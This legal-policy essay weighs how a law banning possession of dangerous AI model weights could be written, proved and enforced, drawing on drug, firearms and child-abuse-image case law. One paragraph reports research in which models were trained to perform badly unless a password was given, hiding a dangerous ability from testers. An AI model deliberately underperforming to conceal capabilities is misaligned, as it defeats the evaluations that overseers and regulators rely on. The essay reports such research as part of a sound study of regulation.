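
A purpose test would forbid a model based on what somebody made or adapted it to do, as Britain's section 46A does for child abuse images. The test would cover a model fine-tuned for fraud, even if it were small, cheap and no more capable than a legal one, but would miss nearly all frontier models, stolen or published, because their developers made them for general use.

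As with image models, a prosecutor would usually need evidence from outside the file. *FALC*, a study of AI forensics (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), found no established technique for working out a model's intended purpose or abilities from the model itself, or for showing that it is the product of theft. Investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether a developer introduced a property deliberately or by accident. *FALC* recommends starting with ordinary documents, such as design notes, test results and version histories. Those may be enough to convict the person who trained the model. But someone who received the file second-hand may have none of these documents, so the prosecutor would need to find them elsewhere and then show what the recipient knew.

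### A legal model with an illegal add-on

Suppose a popular open-weight model has 70 billion parameters and is legal everywhere. It writes good code but rarely manages to build a working exploit. A ransomware gang trains an add-on file that makes the model good at building exploits. For each table of weights W that it alters, the add-on stores only two thin tables, B and A, and the computer uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million numbers, whereas B and A together might contain about 262,000. With four such tables altered in each of 80 layers, the add-on would take up about 170 megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the base model.

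Under an ability test, neither file is illegal to possess on its own. The base model fails the exploit test and the add-on can't run by itself, so only the combination passes. A compute threshold would depend almost entirely on the base model, because training the add-on takes comparatively little compute. A hash list could include the add-on, but it would stop matching once somebody saved the file again with a small change. A fingerprint that reliably survives fine-tuning would show that the combined model came from the base model, but it would show the same for every lawful fine-tune, so it couldn't identify which one can hack.

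A purpose test gives the most sensible answer by treating the add-on as contraband but not the base model. Holding both is more dangerous because the holder can start using them at once, but the difference is small when anyone can download the base model in less than an hour. If the offence required both files, the gang's members could each keep the add-on and download the base model to a rented server when they needed it. It would be better to ban the add-on and treat having both as evidence that the holder planned to use it, or as grounds for a heavier sentence.

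The answer changes if the base model is stolen and hard to get, because the base model is then the dangerous thing to possess, and an add-on is of little use without it. US machine-gun law covers both situations. A part designed solely to convert an ordinary gun into a machine gun counts as a machine gun by itself, and so does a set of parts from which someone could assemble one, if the same person controls them all. But copying the rule on sets of parts would be unwise for published models, because millions of people have a base model, and some will also have an add-on that gives it a dangerous ability they don't know about.

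### How drug law has chased variants

Drug legislators have faced a similar problem for decades. Governments traditionally ban substances by listing them by name, which is called scheduling. Chemists then slightly alter a banned molecule and sell the new drug, which has much the same effect but is not yet on the list. The US Second Circuit appeals court described a typical case in which a man who had used MDMA searched the internet for something similar and found a Chinese seller offering 4-MMC, a stimulant that was not on the federal schedules at the time.

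Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. An analogue has a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in one of the two strictest schedules, and it either has a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system or is claimed or intended by the seller to have one. If someone intends it for human consumption, federal law treats it as a drug in the strictest schedule. The Second Circuit called it "arguably unclear" whether the definition requires a prosecutor to prove similarity of both structure and effect, and assumed, as the parties had, that it does.

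The Supreme Court considered what the accused must know in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects similar to those of cocaine and methamphetamine, often in packaging marked "not for human consumption". The trial judge told the jury to convict if McFadden had knowingly distributed a substance with effects like those of a controlled drug and had meant people to consume it. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough, and that prosecutors must show the accused knew either that the substance was controlled, even without knowing which substance it was, or which specific substance it was and what features made it an analogue of a controlled drug, even without having heard of the Analogue Act.

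Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the result but objected to letting prosecutors rely only on a defendant's knowledge of a substance's identity. Everyone knows heroin is illegal, but he doubted that many readers would know that, of two cough suppressants, hydrocodone is a controlled drug and dextromethorphan is not. Model names would cause the same difficulty. A programmer may know that a file is a 4-bit merge of two particular models without knowing that one of them is on a government list.

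An analogue law for weights could require both descent from a listed model and a similar dangerous ability. That would spare harmless derivatives, but like the Act, it wouldn't cover things that have the same effect but a different structure. In 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) went further and temporarily banned a whole class of fentanyl-related chemicals in advance, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. Nitazenes, which are also powerful synthetic opioids, have a different structure, so the ban didn't cover them. Similarly, a law based on descent probably wouldn't cover distilled models.

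Britain tried defining drugs by effect alone. The *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* covers any substance that can have a psychoactive effect on a person who consumes it, apart from listed exemptions such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. One of its aims was to end the game of "cat and mouse" over new variants. But Parliament did not pair this broad definition with a general possession offence. Outside prisons, the Act punishes production and supply. The Beckley Foundation, which campaigns for drug reform, called even that restraint a "mixed blessing at best" in *A Response to the Government Review of the Blindly Misinformed Psychoactive Substances* (2018).

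The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that the law had largely ended open sales. Police identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling these drugs, and use fell considerably among adults overall, mainly because fewer 16-to-24-year-olds took them. The courts also upheld the definition in every type of challenge the review recorded. But street dealers took over much of the supply, and new substances kept appearing, though the evidence for new substances came from a small number of samples. Because the ban was nationwide, there was no comparison group, so the review could not prove that the Act caused the changes.

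The Act's definition therefore covered new variants but did not stop people from developing them. Britain has also continued to name drugs individually, as it did with nitrous oxide in 2023, partly because naming a drug brings stronger penalties and makes possessing it an offence. A ban on any model "capable of hacking" would need far more exemptions than the drugs Act does, because the same ability helps companies test their own systems.

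### Who would update the list?

In Britain, an advisory council of experts recommends drugs for control and ministers decide, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament. In the US, the DEA can list a drug temporarily after 30 days' notice, for two years with a possible one-year extension. For models, the UK's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could run the tests. A minister or an agency head could then decide which weights to forbid, since criminal liability should not follow automatically from a test score.

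Thirty days is slow for software, given that Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks and people can make and upload compressed copies within hours of a release. The process could still work if the government listed only original models and let a derivatives clause cover the rest, because only a few new models a year are among the most capable. It would also help to start testing before the weights are public, as an agency could have done with GLM-5.4, which Zhipu opened to subscribers first. Stolen weights would not need an ability test, and an emergency order could list them as soon as the developer reported the theft.

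Criminals could learn from a public list which models a government considers most dangerous. Listing a stolen model that few people know about might set off the search for copies that the law was meant to prevent. A secret list would avoid this, but people couldn't reasonably be expected to obey it without knowing what was on it.

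## What would the holder have to know?

People could look up banned models on a public list, but many would still not know whether a file on their computer came from one of them. Probably the hardest choice in designing the offence is how much knowledge a prosecutor must prove. If prosecutors don't have to prove any, courts will convict people who didn't know what they had, but requiring proof of a criminal purpose would remove most of the offence's advantage over attempt and conspiracy charges.

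A possession law could require the holder to know that the file is there, what it is or can do, or that having it is illegal. Courts nearly always require that the accused knew the thing was there. They disagree about whether the accused must also know what it is, and they only sometimes require knowledge that having it is illegal.

### Knowing that the file is there

English courts have worked out what a person must know to possess a computer file mostly in cases about child abuse images. In *Atkins* (2000), a man had viewed such images online, and without his knowledge his computer had automatically saved copies in its cache, a store of temporary files. A magistrate convicted him of possessing the copies, but the High Court ruled that prosecutors had to show he knew of them, as the Court of Appeal recounted in *Cyprian Okoro (No 3) v R* (2018).

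AI software creates the same problem. Popular tools for running open-weight models download the weights the first time a program needs them, then keep them in a cache folder. A programmer who tried a model once may still have many gigabytes of weights on their computer months later. Under *Atkins*, the programmer would not possess that copy if they didn't know it was there, though someone who uses these tools every day might struggle to convince a jury that they didn't know.

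Deleting a file often leaves its data on the disk until something else overwrites it, which raises the question of whether the person still possesses the file. In *Regina v Porter* (2006), the accused had deleted a large number of images that only specialist software could recover, and he didn't have that software. The Court of Appeal held that he no longer possessed them because he had put them "beyond his reach", like someone who destroys a printed photograph. So a computer expert with recovery tools may still possess files that a less skilled person would not. *Indecent images deleted from computers*, a commentary in Police Professional, called this "obviously unsatisfactory".

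The *Porter* rule is mostly helpful for model weights, because most people could comply with a ban by ordinary deletion. Companies would have more to do, because many back up their servers automatically and keep the backups for months or years. If the IT department can restore a banned model from a backup, the company arguably still controls it.

### Knowing what the file is

In 1966 a London police officer stopped a van driven by Reginald Warner and found 20,000 amphetamine tablets in a box. Warner said he had gone to a café to collect perfume from a man called Bill, found two parcels there and assumed both contained perfume. The trial judge told the jury that controlling the box was enough to convict and that ignorance of its contents could only reduce the sentence.

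In *Warner v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968), the House of Lords ruled that the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly. The offence did not require a guilty mind, but a person who is completely mistaken about what kind of thing is in a parcel may not possess the contents. A mistake about quality is no excuse, so someone who knows they have tablets possesses them even if they think the tablets are aspirin. Someone who suspects that something is wrong, or who could have opened the parcel and did not, generally possesses the contents too. Warner still lost his appeal, because the judges thought any properly instructed jury would have convicted him.

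If someone believes that a hacking model is a model for writing stories, an English court would probably treat that as a mistake of quality rather than kind, since both are language models, and the holder would therefore possess it. The rule about opening the parcel fits weights badly, because a person can open the file and chat with the model for weeks without learning that it is good at hacking.

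English law often deals with such mistakes through a reverse burden. Lord Pearce suggested one in *Warner*, and the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 lets defendants in drug possession cases avoid conviction by proving that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what they had. The Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *Cheung* (2009), which involved a man with a bag of pornographic DVDs. Prosecutors had to prove he knew there were DVDs in the bag, but not that he knew what was on them. He could raise his ignorance of the contents as a defence.

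The fairness of a reverse burden depends on what "prove" means. If the accused must show that their account is more likely than not to be true, a jury that sees a 40% chance that they are telling the truth has to convict, although it would have to acquit under the ordinary rule. In *Lambert* (2001), a man said he did not know that his bag contained drugs. The House of Lords said that courts could read the 1971 Act as imposing "only an evidential burden", as the Law Gazette reported. The accused would then have to point to some evidence of ignorance, which the prosecutor must disprove beyond reasonable doubt. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases* notes that this part of the ruling was not strictly binding, because the Human Rights Act did not apply to Lambert's trial, but later courts have followed it.

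The accused bears the heavier burden in cases about child abuse images. Cyprian Okoro had an illegal video in a password-protected area of his phone. Somebody had sent it to him on WhatsApp, and he said he had moved it there by mistake and never watched it. An expert could not tell whether anybody had played it. The judge told the jury that Okoro had to prove his defence on the balance of probabilities, and the jury convicted him. Under the ordinary rule, the lack of evidence about viewing would have counted against the prosecution. Section 46A in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closely follows the wording of the older law on images, so people accused of possessing an image-generator will probably bear the heavier burden too.

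American courts are more willing to assume that the legislature wanted prosecutors to prove knowledge, even when the statute doesn't mention it. Federal agents searching Harold Staples's home found a rifle that normally fires one shot at a time. Someone had filed away the metal stop that prevents automatic fire and fitted parts from a military rifle. These changes made it a machine gun, and it was not registered. Staples testified that it had never fired automatically while he had it. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew of the features that made it a machine gun.

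The Court reasoned that about half of American homes contained a gun, so owning one would not alert people to strict regulation. It added that a gun may give no outward sign that it fires automatically, and that ordinary wear can turn a legal gun into a machine gun. It also weighed the penalty of up to ten years in prison. Open-weight models are likewise common, lawful and hard to judge from the outside, so an American court would probably require similar knowledge unless Congress clearly ruled that out.

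Congress should therefore explicitly state the mental element in any such law. Two years after *Staples*, *Department Memorandum* (Keeney, 1996) told federal prosecutors that appeals courts disagreed about whether the ruling covered every weapon regulated by the National Firearms Act.

Even the word "knowingly" can leave doubt about which facts the accused must know. In *United States v. X-Citement Video, Inc* (1994), a company had sold an undercover police officer pornographic videos of an actress who was under 18 when she made them. The most natural reading of the statute required only that the seller knowingly ship a tape. The Supreme Court held that sellers also had to know the performer was a minor, partly because the natural reading would make criminals of a courier carrying a box labelled "film" and a pharmacist returning a customer's developed photographs.

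Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that people who choose to deal in hard-core pornography should have to make sure the performers are adults. That reasoning might justify a stricter rule for someone who buys models on a criminal forum, but it is much less persuasive for someone who downloads a popular model from Hugging Face.

### Knowing that one may not have it

Not knowing the law is generally no defence. But many possession offences apply only to people without a licence or other permission, and a court must then decide whether the accused had to know they lacked it.

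The Supreme Court has required different levels of knowledge for different objects. In *Freed* (1971), a man who knew he had hand grenades was guilty even if he did not know that they were unregistered, because few people would think it innocent to own grenades. In *Liparota* (1985), a man accused of unlawfully acquiring food stamps had to know that his conduct was unauthorised. The Court worried that the law would otherwise punish a lot of apparently innocent behaviour. Published weights look more like food stamps, and a stolen frontier model looks more like a grenade, at least to a holder who knows what it is.

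*Rehaif v. United States* (2019) extended the knowledge requirement to facts about the holder. Hamid Rehaif came to the US on a student visa and was no longer enrolled at university when he fired two guns at a shooting range. Federal law bars several groups from possessing guns, including convicted felons and people unlawfully in the country. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove Rehaif knew he belonged to a barred group. He could therefore rely on a mistake about his immigration status, though not on ignorance of the gun law.

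A researcher might know that a model is banned but wrongly believe that her university's licence covers her. If the statute punishes anyone who "knowingly" possesses the model without a licence, *Rehaif* suggests that her mistake would be a defence. A researcher who has never heard of the ban would have a weaker case, unless the statute required a "wilful" violation.

Justice Samuel Alito predicted in dissent that *Rehaif* would make some convictions significantly harder and swamp the courts with challenges to old ones. The number of convictions doesn't seem to have collapsed. The US Sentencing Commission counted 7,647 people convicted under this law in the year to September 2019, which included the first three months after the ruling, and 6,782 in the following year, when the pandemic disrupted the courts. The number rose to 8,688 in 2022 and fell to 7,245 in 2025, according to its *18 U.S.C.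 § 922(g) Firearms Offenses*. Changes in crime and policing also affected these totals, so they don't measure the effect of the ruling alone.

In *Greer v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also made old convictions harder to challenge. It held that defendants who had not raised the issue at trial could win on appeal only if they gave a good reason to think they would have offered evidence that they did not know they were felons. Several earlier felony convictions are substantial evidence that a person knew they were a felon. In 2025, 89% of people convicted under the gun law were barred from having a gun because of a previous felony.

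*Rehaif* does not seem to have hindered prosecutions much, because most people remember being convicted of a serious crime. Prosecutors would have the same advantage under a licensing system for weights, since someone who has never applied for a licence usually knows that they don't have one. But there is no comparable reason to expect people to know where a file came from.

### Why weights are harder to recognise

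A gun owner can fire the gun at a range and a chemist can test a packet of powder, but opening a weights file doesn't show what the model can do. The file contains the names and sizes of many tables, followed by billions of numbers. These show the model's general design, which hundreds of harmless models may share.

Asking a model what it is can also mislead the holder. In late 2024, users found that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, probably because its training data included text from ChatGPT. Testing a model's abilities takes much more skill, and even specialists' results vary with how they run the test. An ordinary holder who tried a few hacking questions and got poor replies would have learned very little about what the model could do.

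Some models may also hide an ability until the user enters a trigger. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password. A model that is dangerous in the hands of someone who knows the password would seem poor to anyone else with the same file. Further training on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability, so an expert might discover it. A hobbyist probably would not, and neither would a company that tested the model only on its own work.

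Some people don't know they have a model at all. Office software, phone apps and customer service systems can include weights that the supplier doesn't mention, and the supplier may itself have bought the model from somebody else. Under the English approach, a firm that knew about the software but not the model inside it might argue that it was mistaken about the kind of thing it had. That argument would be much weaker if the supplier had advertised the software as AI.

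### Three holders under four rules

Suppose a government bans unlicensed possession of an open-weight model that is unusually good at hacking, and of all its derivatives. Three holders have no licence. A security researcher uses the original model to find flaws in her clients' systems. A hobbyist has downloaded a model called "Storyteller", which an anonymous user made by merging the original with two other models. A firm runs a helpdesk system on its own server, unaware that the supplier built it from a derivative.

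The table shows the likely results. Strict liability here means that the prosecutor must prove the holder knew about the file or software, but not that the holder knew which model it was. The reverse burden lets holders avoid conviction by proving that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect that the file or software was a banned model.

| Holder | Strict liability | Reverse burden | Knowledge | Intent to misuse |
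|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security researcher | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Hobbyist | Guilty | Uncertain | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Firm | Guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty until someone finds out | Not guilty |

Under strict liability, all three would be guilty, although none of them wants to harm anyone. English firearms law has produced results like this. In *Deyemi and Edwards* (2007), the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men who had an electric stun gun and said they had thought it was a torch. The hobbyist and the firm would have to rely on prosecutors choosing not to charge them.

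The reverse burden helps the firm more than the hobbyist. A firm usually has a contract, an invoice and perhaps a written assurance from the supplier that the model is legal. The hobbyist's only evidence may be a download page that has since disappeared. If a stranger commented on that page that "Storyteller" was good at writing exploits, a jury might decide that the hobbyist had cause to suspect something, even if he never read the comment.

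A knowledge requirement protects the hobbyist who doesn't know what he has, but not the security researcher, who does. If the law also required proof that she knew her possession was unauthorised, she would be safe only until somebody told her that she needed a licence. To protect her, the law would have to exempt her work or require criminal intent.

It is hard to decide whose knowledge counts as the firm's. Under US federal law, a company can be responsible for what an employee knows and does at work. If a junior engineer noticed the banned model's name in a settings file and forgot to report it, a prosecutor could argue that the firm had known from that day. A fair law would give the firm time to replace the system after discovering the problem. If the supplier ran the model on its own servers, the firm would not possess the weights and would not face this problem.

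Suppliers are usually better able to check than their customers are. In *X-Citement Video*, the Supreme Court said that producers of pornographic films can be convicted without proof that they knew a performer was under age, because they meet the performers and can ask for identification. A supplier that fine-tunes a model should likewise keep a record of where it got the weights, and a law could reasonably demand more of the supplier than of its customers.

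Requiring knowledge also makes it harder to convict the guilty. Suppose a ransomware gang renames the same banned model "Storyteller" and keeps it on a rented server. If the police find the file before the gang has used it, its members can give the same explanation as the hobbyist. The prosecutor would need messages, search histories or payments showing that they knew what the file was. A conspiracy case requires much the same evidence, and people who plan ahead can avoid leaving it.

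In *Staples*, the Supreme Court was confident that prosecutors could usually prove knowledge from the circumstances, since anyone who fires a machine gun will notice that it is automatic. Using weights can also reveal what they can do. Server records showing that the gang had asked the model for working exploits and got them would be good evidence that it knew. But by then the gang might already have attacked someone, and a possession offence is attractive mainly because it would let police intervene earlier.

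Courts can partly close this gap by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In the US, the accused must have believed that the fact was very likely true and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Someone who buys an unnamed model on a criminal forum and tells the seller not to say where it came from would probably meet that test, but someone who merely fails to research a download would not.

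Requiring intent to misuse the model would protect all three holders, but prosecutors would again have to prove what the gang planned to do. Britain's laws on fraud and hacking tools already take this approach, so a new offence there would mainly help with other dangers, such as biological weapons.

A knowledge requirement would work better for stolen weights than for published ones. Few people could get stolen weights without realising that something was wrong, whereas innocent and guilty holders can download published weights from the same website. For models fine-tuned for crime, knowledge would be easier to prove against the makers than against later recipients.

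### Is it fair to punish someone for a risk?

Even a holder who knows everything about a banned model may not intend to harm anyone. In 2011 Andrew Ashworth, a criminal law scholar at Oxford, argued that many possession offences aimed at preventing serious harm are unfair because they punish people, whether or not they intend harm, for what they or somebody else might later do.

Criminal law normally applies only when someone has at least attempted a crime or agreed to commit one. A person who keeps an illegal gun in a cupboard may have done neither, and may never decide to use it. Punishing them assumes that they cannot be trusted to make the right choice later. If the feared harm would come from a burglar who steals the gun, the owner is even less directly responsible for it. Sentencing is also difficult because the judge has no actual or intended harm to measure the punishment against.

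Ashworth accepted some possession offences, namely those that require proof of a further criminal intent and those that punish people for failing to keep a dangerous object safe. On this view, the law could punish someone for possessing weights in order to commit a crime, and perhaps for storing frontier weights carelessly. It would be much harder to justify punishing the security researcher merely for having a banned model without a licence.

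Defenders of preventive offences reply that the law already punishes people for creating risks. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed a crime. Keeping smallpox in a home freezer would endanger the neighbours even if the owner meant no harm, because it could be released by accident or stolen. A hobbyist with a stolen frontier model on a poorly secured computer creates a similar danger, since a thief can copy the file without the hobbyist noticing. This reply is good for stolen weights but weaker for published ones, because a thief could download the same file without breaking in.

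The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed in *Harm to Others* (1984) that the graver a harm is, the less likely it needs to be before the law may forbid conduct that risks it. Legislators should also consider how valuable the conduct is. If a model could really help an amateur cause a pandemic, even a very small chance of misuse might justify a ban. But possessing the model can also be very valuable. If a million people download a model and 100 of them would use it for a serious crime, a ban would threaten 9,999 other people with prison for every person who would commit such a crime, including many who use the model to write software or protect their systems.

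Defenders can answer that those people have a choice. Once the government has announced the ban and given them time to delete the file, anyone who knowingly keeps it breaks a clear rule, and the law punishes that decision instead of a predicted crime. One more copy may add almost nothing to the danger, but the same is true of one person's pollution, and pollution rules still have to apply to everyone. This is probably the best defence of banning published weights. It works only if the holder knows what the file is, so it cannot justify strict liability for the hobbyist or the firm. It also assumes that enough people would obey to reduce the danger, and the 100 criminals have the least reason to delete their copies.

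## Could the police find the files, and whom would they charge?

The police could find some of the files, mainly on hosting sites, on file-sharing networks and on computers seized for other reasons. They would rarely find weights kept offline. If the government banned a popular published model, the police would catch so few of the people who had it that whom they charged would depend largely on whom they were already investigating.

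### How illegal files come to light

Child abuse images are the best comparison, because police have been searching computers for them for decades. American companies that learn of such images on their services must report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports of suspected child exploitation in 2025. Members of the public sent about 170,000 of them, less than 1%, and online companies sent the rest.

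Companies find many of these images by checking users' files against a list of known hashes. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. US law requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it. Just over 300 companies sent any reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than 75% of the total. Detection also depends on whether the law lets companies scan. When EU privacy rules stopped companies from scanning voluntarily in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption took effect, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. That exemption expired on 3 April 2026.

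A site like Hugging Face could check public uploads against a list of banned models, preferably using fingerprints instead of exact hashes. Private cloud storage is harder to check because the files are huge and the company can't match files that a customer encrypted before uploading. After a match, police would still have to find out who was responsible. More than 10% of the reports companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 did not contain enough information for it to work out where the offence had happened. Amazon's AI division sent over 1.1 million reports about possible abuse images in training data, but none of the reports included usable information about an offender or a victim.

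Download logs would help more with weights than with images, because most people get models from a few large sites. In their study of AI forensics, Staeves and colleagues conclude that investigators can obtain and analyse access logs and hosting contracts with established methods. Billing records may be the only evidence when investigators can't get the model itself. But a log of someone downloading a file doesn't prove that they still have it. If the government bans a model a year after its release, most people in the log will have downloaded it legally, and many will have since deleted it. Staeves and colleagues also point out that the log's location determines which country's legal process applies. The FBI could get a court order for an American site's records, but it would struggle to get them from ModelScope, the equivalent of Hugging Face run by the Chinese company Alibaba.

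File-sharing networks are easier to watch. On BitTorrent, the best-known, downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another and can see each other's internet addresses. Police can join and record the addresses, and American police find many holders of abuse images this way. This would probably be the best method in the first days after a leak, since Meta's LLaMA weights spread by BitTorrent in 2023. But it finds only people who are sharing the file at the time, and an address identifies an internet connection, not a person. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the user's connection by routing traffic through another company's servers.

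Tips from the public would matter more for weights than one would expect from the NCMEC figures. A stolen model is valuable, so its holder has colleagues, customers and rivals who might tip off the police. Fine-tunes made for crime also need buyers, and an undercover officer can pose as one.

Finally, police may find a model while searching a computer for something else. A file of 1.5 terabytes is hard to overlook, but an add-on of 170 megabytes could be mistaken for an ordinary video. Encryption can hide either. British police can order a suspect to hand over a password, and a suspect who refuses can be imprisoned for up to two years, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. American courts disagree about whether the constitutional right against self-incrimination protects people from such orders.

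### Weights kept offline

Scanning and network monitoring cannot find a portable drive in a drawer. Only a tip, an old download record or a search for some other reason would lead police to it. Some police forces have dogs that can smell a chemical used in storage devices, but the dogs cannot tell what is on a drive.

Running a very large model leaves more evidence than storing it. A server with eight H100 chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly eight times the average consumption of an American home, and police have long used electricity records to look for cannabis farms. The holder can avoid this electricity use at home by renting a server, which creates billing records instead, or by running a smaller model on a gaming computer, which looks the same as one used for games.

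Detection would therefore work best against stolen weights soon after the theft, when few copies exist and the developer has a strong reason to hand over its logs. Police would mostly find criminal fine-tunes while investigating fraud or hacking already committed with them, too late to prevent those crimes. For published weights, police may have many download records but little evidence of which holders are worth investigating.

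### What Congress found inside three companies

Companies should be the easiest holders to investigate, because they keep records and employ lawyers. But the two House committees struggled to work out which Chinese models American businesses use, and concluded in their November 2026 report that much of the use is "hard to track".

One reason is that nobody has to buy the models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Both Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had no contract with a Chinese developer and had never paid one. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that spending figures can therefore be a poor guide to how widely companies use these models. Download counts give a rough idea of popularity, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI,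 House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading site over the previous year. But these counts don't measure how much each copy is used, since a single download can serve a million customers or none.

Derivative models are even harder to trace. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised it. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China write that tracing where derivatives end up is "far harder than locating a piece of equipment".

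DoorDash said it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in a "non-trivial" way, which it defined as costing at least $5,000 to run. An engineer's experiment on a spare server would fall below that threshold but still count as possession. DoorDash also said it could replace most of these models almost immediately, but that one, embedded in a larger system, might take up to six months. If a ban had a 30-day grace period, the company could have to either keep that model illegally or delete it before the system could work without it.

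The committees spent seven months on three cases, and the companies involved provided documents and briefings. Police looking for a banned model would have to deal with thousands of companies, some of them unwilling to help. The committees call their cases illustrative, so the findings don't show how common such models are across the economy.

The committees' response relies mostly on disclosure and purchasing rules. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations, including a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. The committees would also keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The Trump administration has considered a milder rule, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration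 weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Companies would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, but would face no new restrictions on using them.

These measures are meant to reduce dependence on China, but a bill of materials would also help enforce a possession law. A helpdesk firm that didn't know what its supplier had installed could look it up. But the list would also prove what the firm knew, so a company that kept careful records would be easier to convict than one that kept none. Ransomware gangs won't publish a bill of materials.

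### Why hidden, common conduct leads to selective charging

If half a million people in a country kept a banned model and the police could handle 250 cases a year, they would charge one holder in 2,000 each year. They could not choose fairly among the holders, because they would not know who most of them were, so they would charge the people whose computers they happened to search.

Suppose two towns each have 1,000 people with banned models, but police search four times as many computers in the first town as in the second. They will find about four times as many banned models in the first town, so conviction figures will make its problem look bigger. That may lead the police to search it even more.

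Murder is easier to detect than possession of model weights because there is usually a body and someone reports it, whereas nobody reports a neighbour for having a model on a hard drive. When weights are stolen, though, the developer reports the theft, and there may be few enough holders for the police to pursue them all.

### Dubber's argument

*Policing Possession* (2001), by the legal scholar Markus Dubber, argues that possession offences had taken over the role of vagrancy laws, giving American police and prosecutors a way to remove people they considered undesirable. Vagrancy laws openly described types of people, such as "habitual loafers", and in 1972 the Supreme Court struck one down for vagueness. A possession law names an object instead, so it looks neutral and survives in court. It also applies inside the home and carries much longer sentences.

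Dubber attributes the appeal of possession offenses to how easily police can detect them and prosecutors can prove them. Whenever police search for evidence of another crime, they may also find things that are illegal to have. If the evidence of the other crime is weak, prosecutors can charge possession instead. One New York jury acquitted a man of several burglaries but convicted him of possessing the stolen goods. The judge sentenced him to 25 years to life for possession alone, on the grounds that he was a professional burglar and a "scourge to the community".

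New York had at least 153 possession offences at the time. In 1998 they led to 106,565 arrests, almost 18% of the state's total, and 31% of those arrested went to prison or jail. Only 295 of the cases ended in a verdict from a judge or jury. According to Dubber, this is because nearly all defendants see that they will lose and plead guilty.

But the judge or jury acquitted in 129 of the 295 verdicts, or 44%. Defendants with a good defence are the most likely to insist on a trial, so the rate can't be applied to everyone arrested, but it does suggest that possession was not always simple to prove. The figures also don't show how often possession was charged in place of another crime, and most people arrested with drugs may have been arrested only for having them.

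Prosecutors could also reasonably defend using possession as a substitute charge when they can't prove a more serious crime. Al Capone was jailed for tax evasion for this reason, and few people think that was unjust. If police are confident that someone broke into a bank's computers but the evidence is in a country that won't share it, they could still act if they found a banned model on the suspect's laptop. But no court would test the accusation that motivated the charge. The police may be wrong about the bank, and a judge who believes them may give a sentence that fits the break-in rather than the possession.

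A British case shows how this can happen with a document. Josh Walker, a student at Aberystwyth University, travelled to Syria and fought with Kurdish forces against Islamic State. Police arrested him at Gatwick airport when he came home in December 2016. Officers found part of *The Anarchist Cookbook*, an old and widely available manual that covers explosives, in his student room, and prosecutors charged him with possessing it. They did not charge him with anything he had done in Syria. Walker said he had printed the document for a role-playing game at a university society. A jury acquitted him in October 2017.

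### What arrest and sentencing figures can show

Drug arrests provide the best-known evidence of unequal enforcement. The American Civil Liberties Union found that in 2018 Black Americans were 3.6 times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, although surveys showed that the two groups used it at similar rates. The surveys strengthen this comparison because they measure use without relying on police records. But they depend on honest answers, miss many homeless people and prisoners, and don't distinguish people who smoke in the street from those who smoke indoors. The figures therefore show a large disparity in arrests, but not how much of it comes from officers' prejudice and how much from decisions about where to patrol.

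There is no such survey for illegal guns. In recent years more than half of those convicted under the main US federal law against prohibited people having guns have been Black, compared with about 14% of the population. Most of these defendants fall under the law because of an earlier felony conviction, so any bias in past policing affects who can be charged under it. In 2023 the US Sentencing Commission reported that Black men received federal sentences 13.4% longer than white men did, after it allowed for factors such as criminal record and type of offence. That figure covers all federal crimes and doesn't account for things a judge may properly consider but the data do not record. It also doesn't cover decisions made before sentencing, such as whom the police searched or whom prosecutors declined to charge.

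In England and Wales, police searched Black people at 3.7 times the rate for white people in the year to March 2024. Most searches were for drugs. Critics argue that the comparison should count only people who are out on the street when police are searching, not everyone who lives in the area. Researchers often compare the results of searches instead, because officers who search one group on weaker suspicion should find less when they search that group. Nationally, searches of Black and white people lead to an arrest or another outcome at broadly similar rates. But the average success rates could match even if officers had excellent grounds for some searches of Black people and almost none for others.

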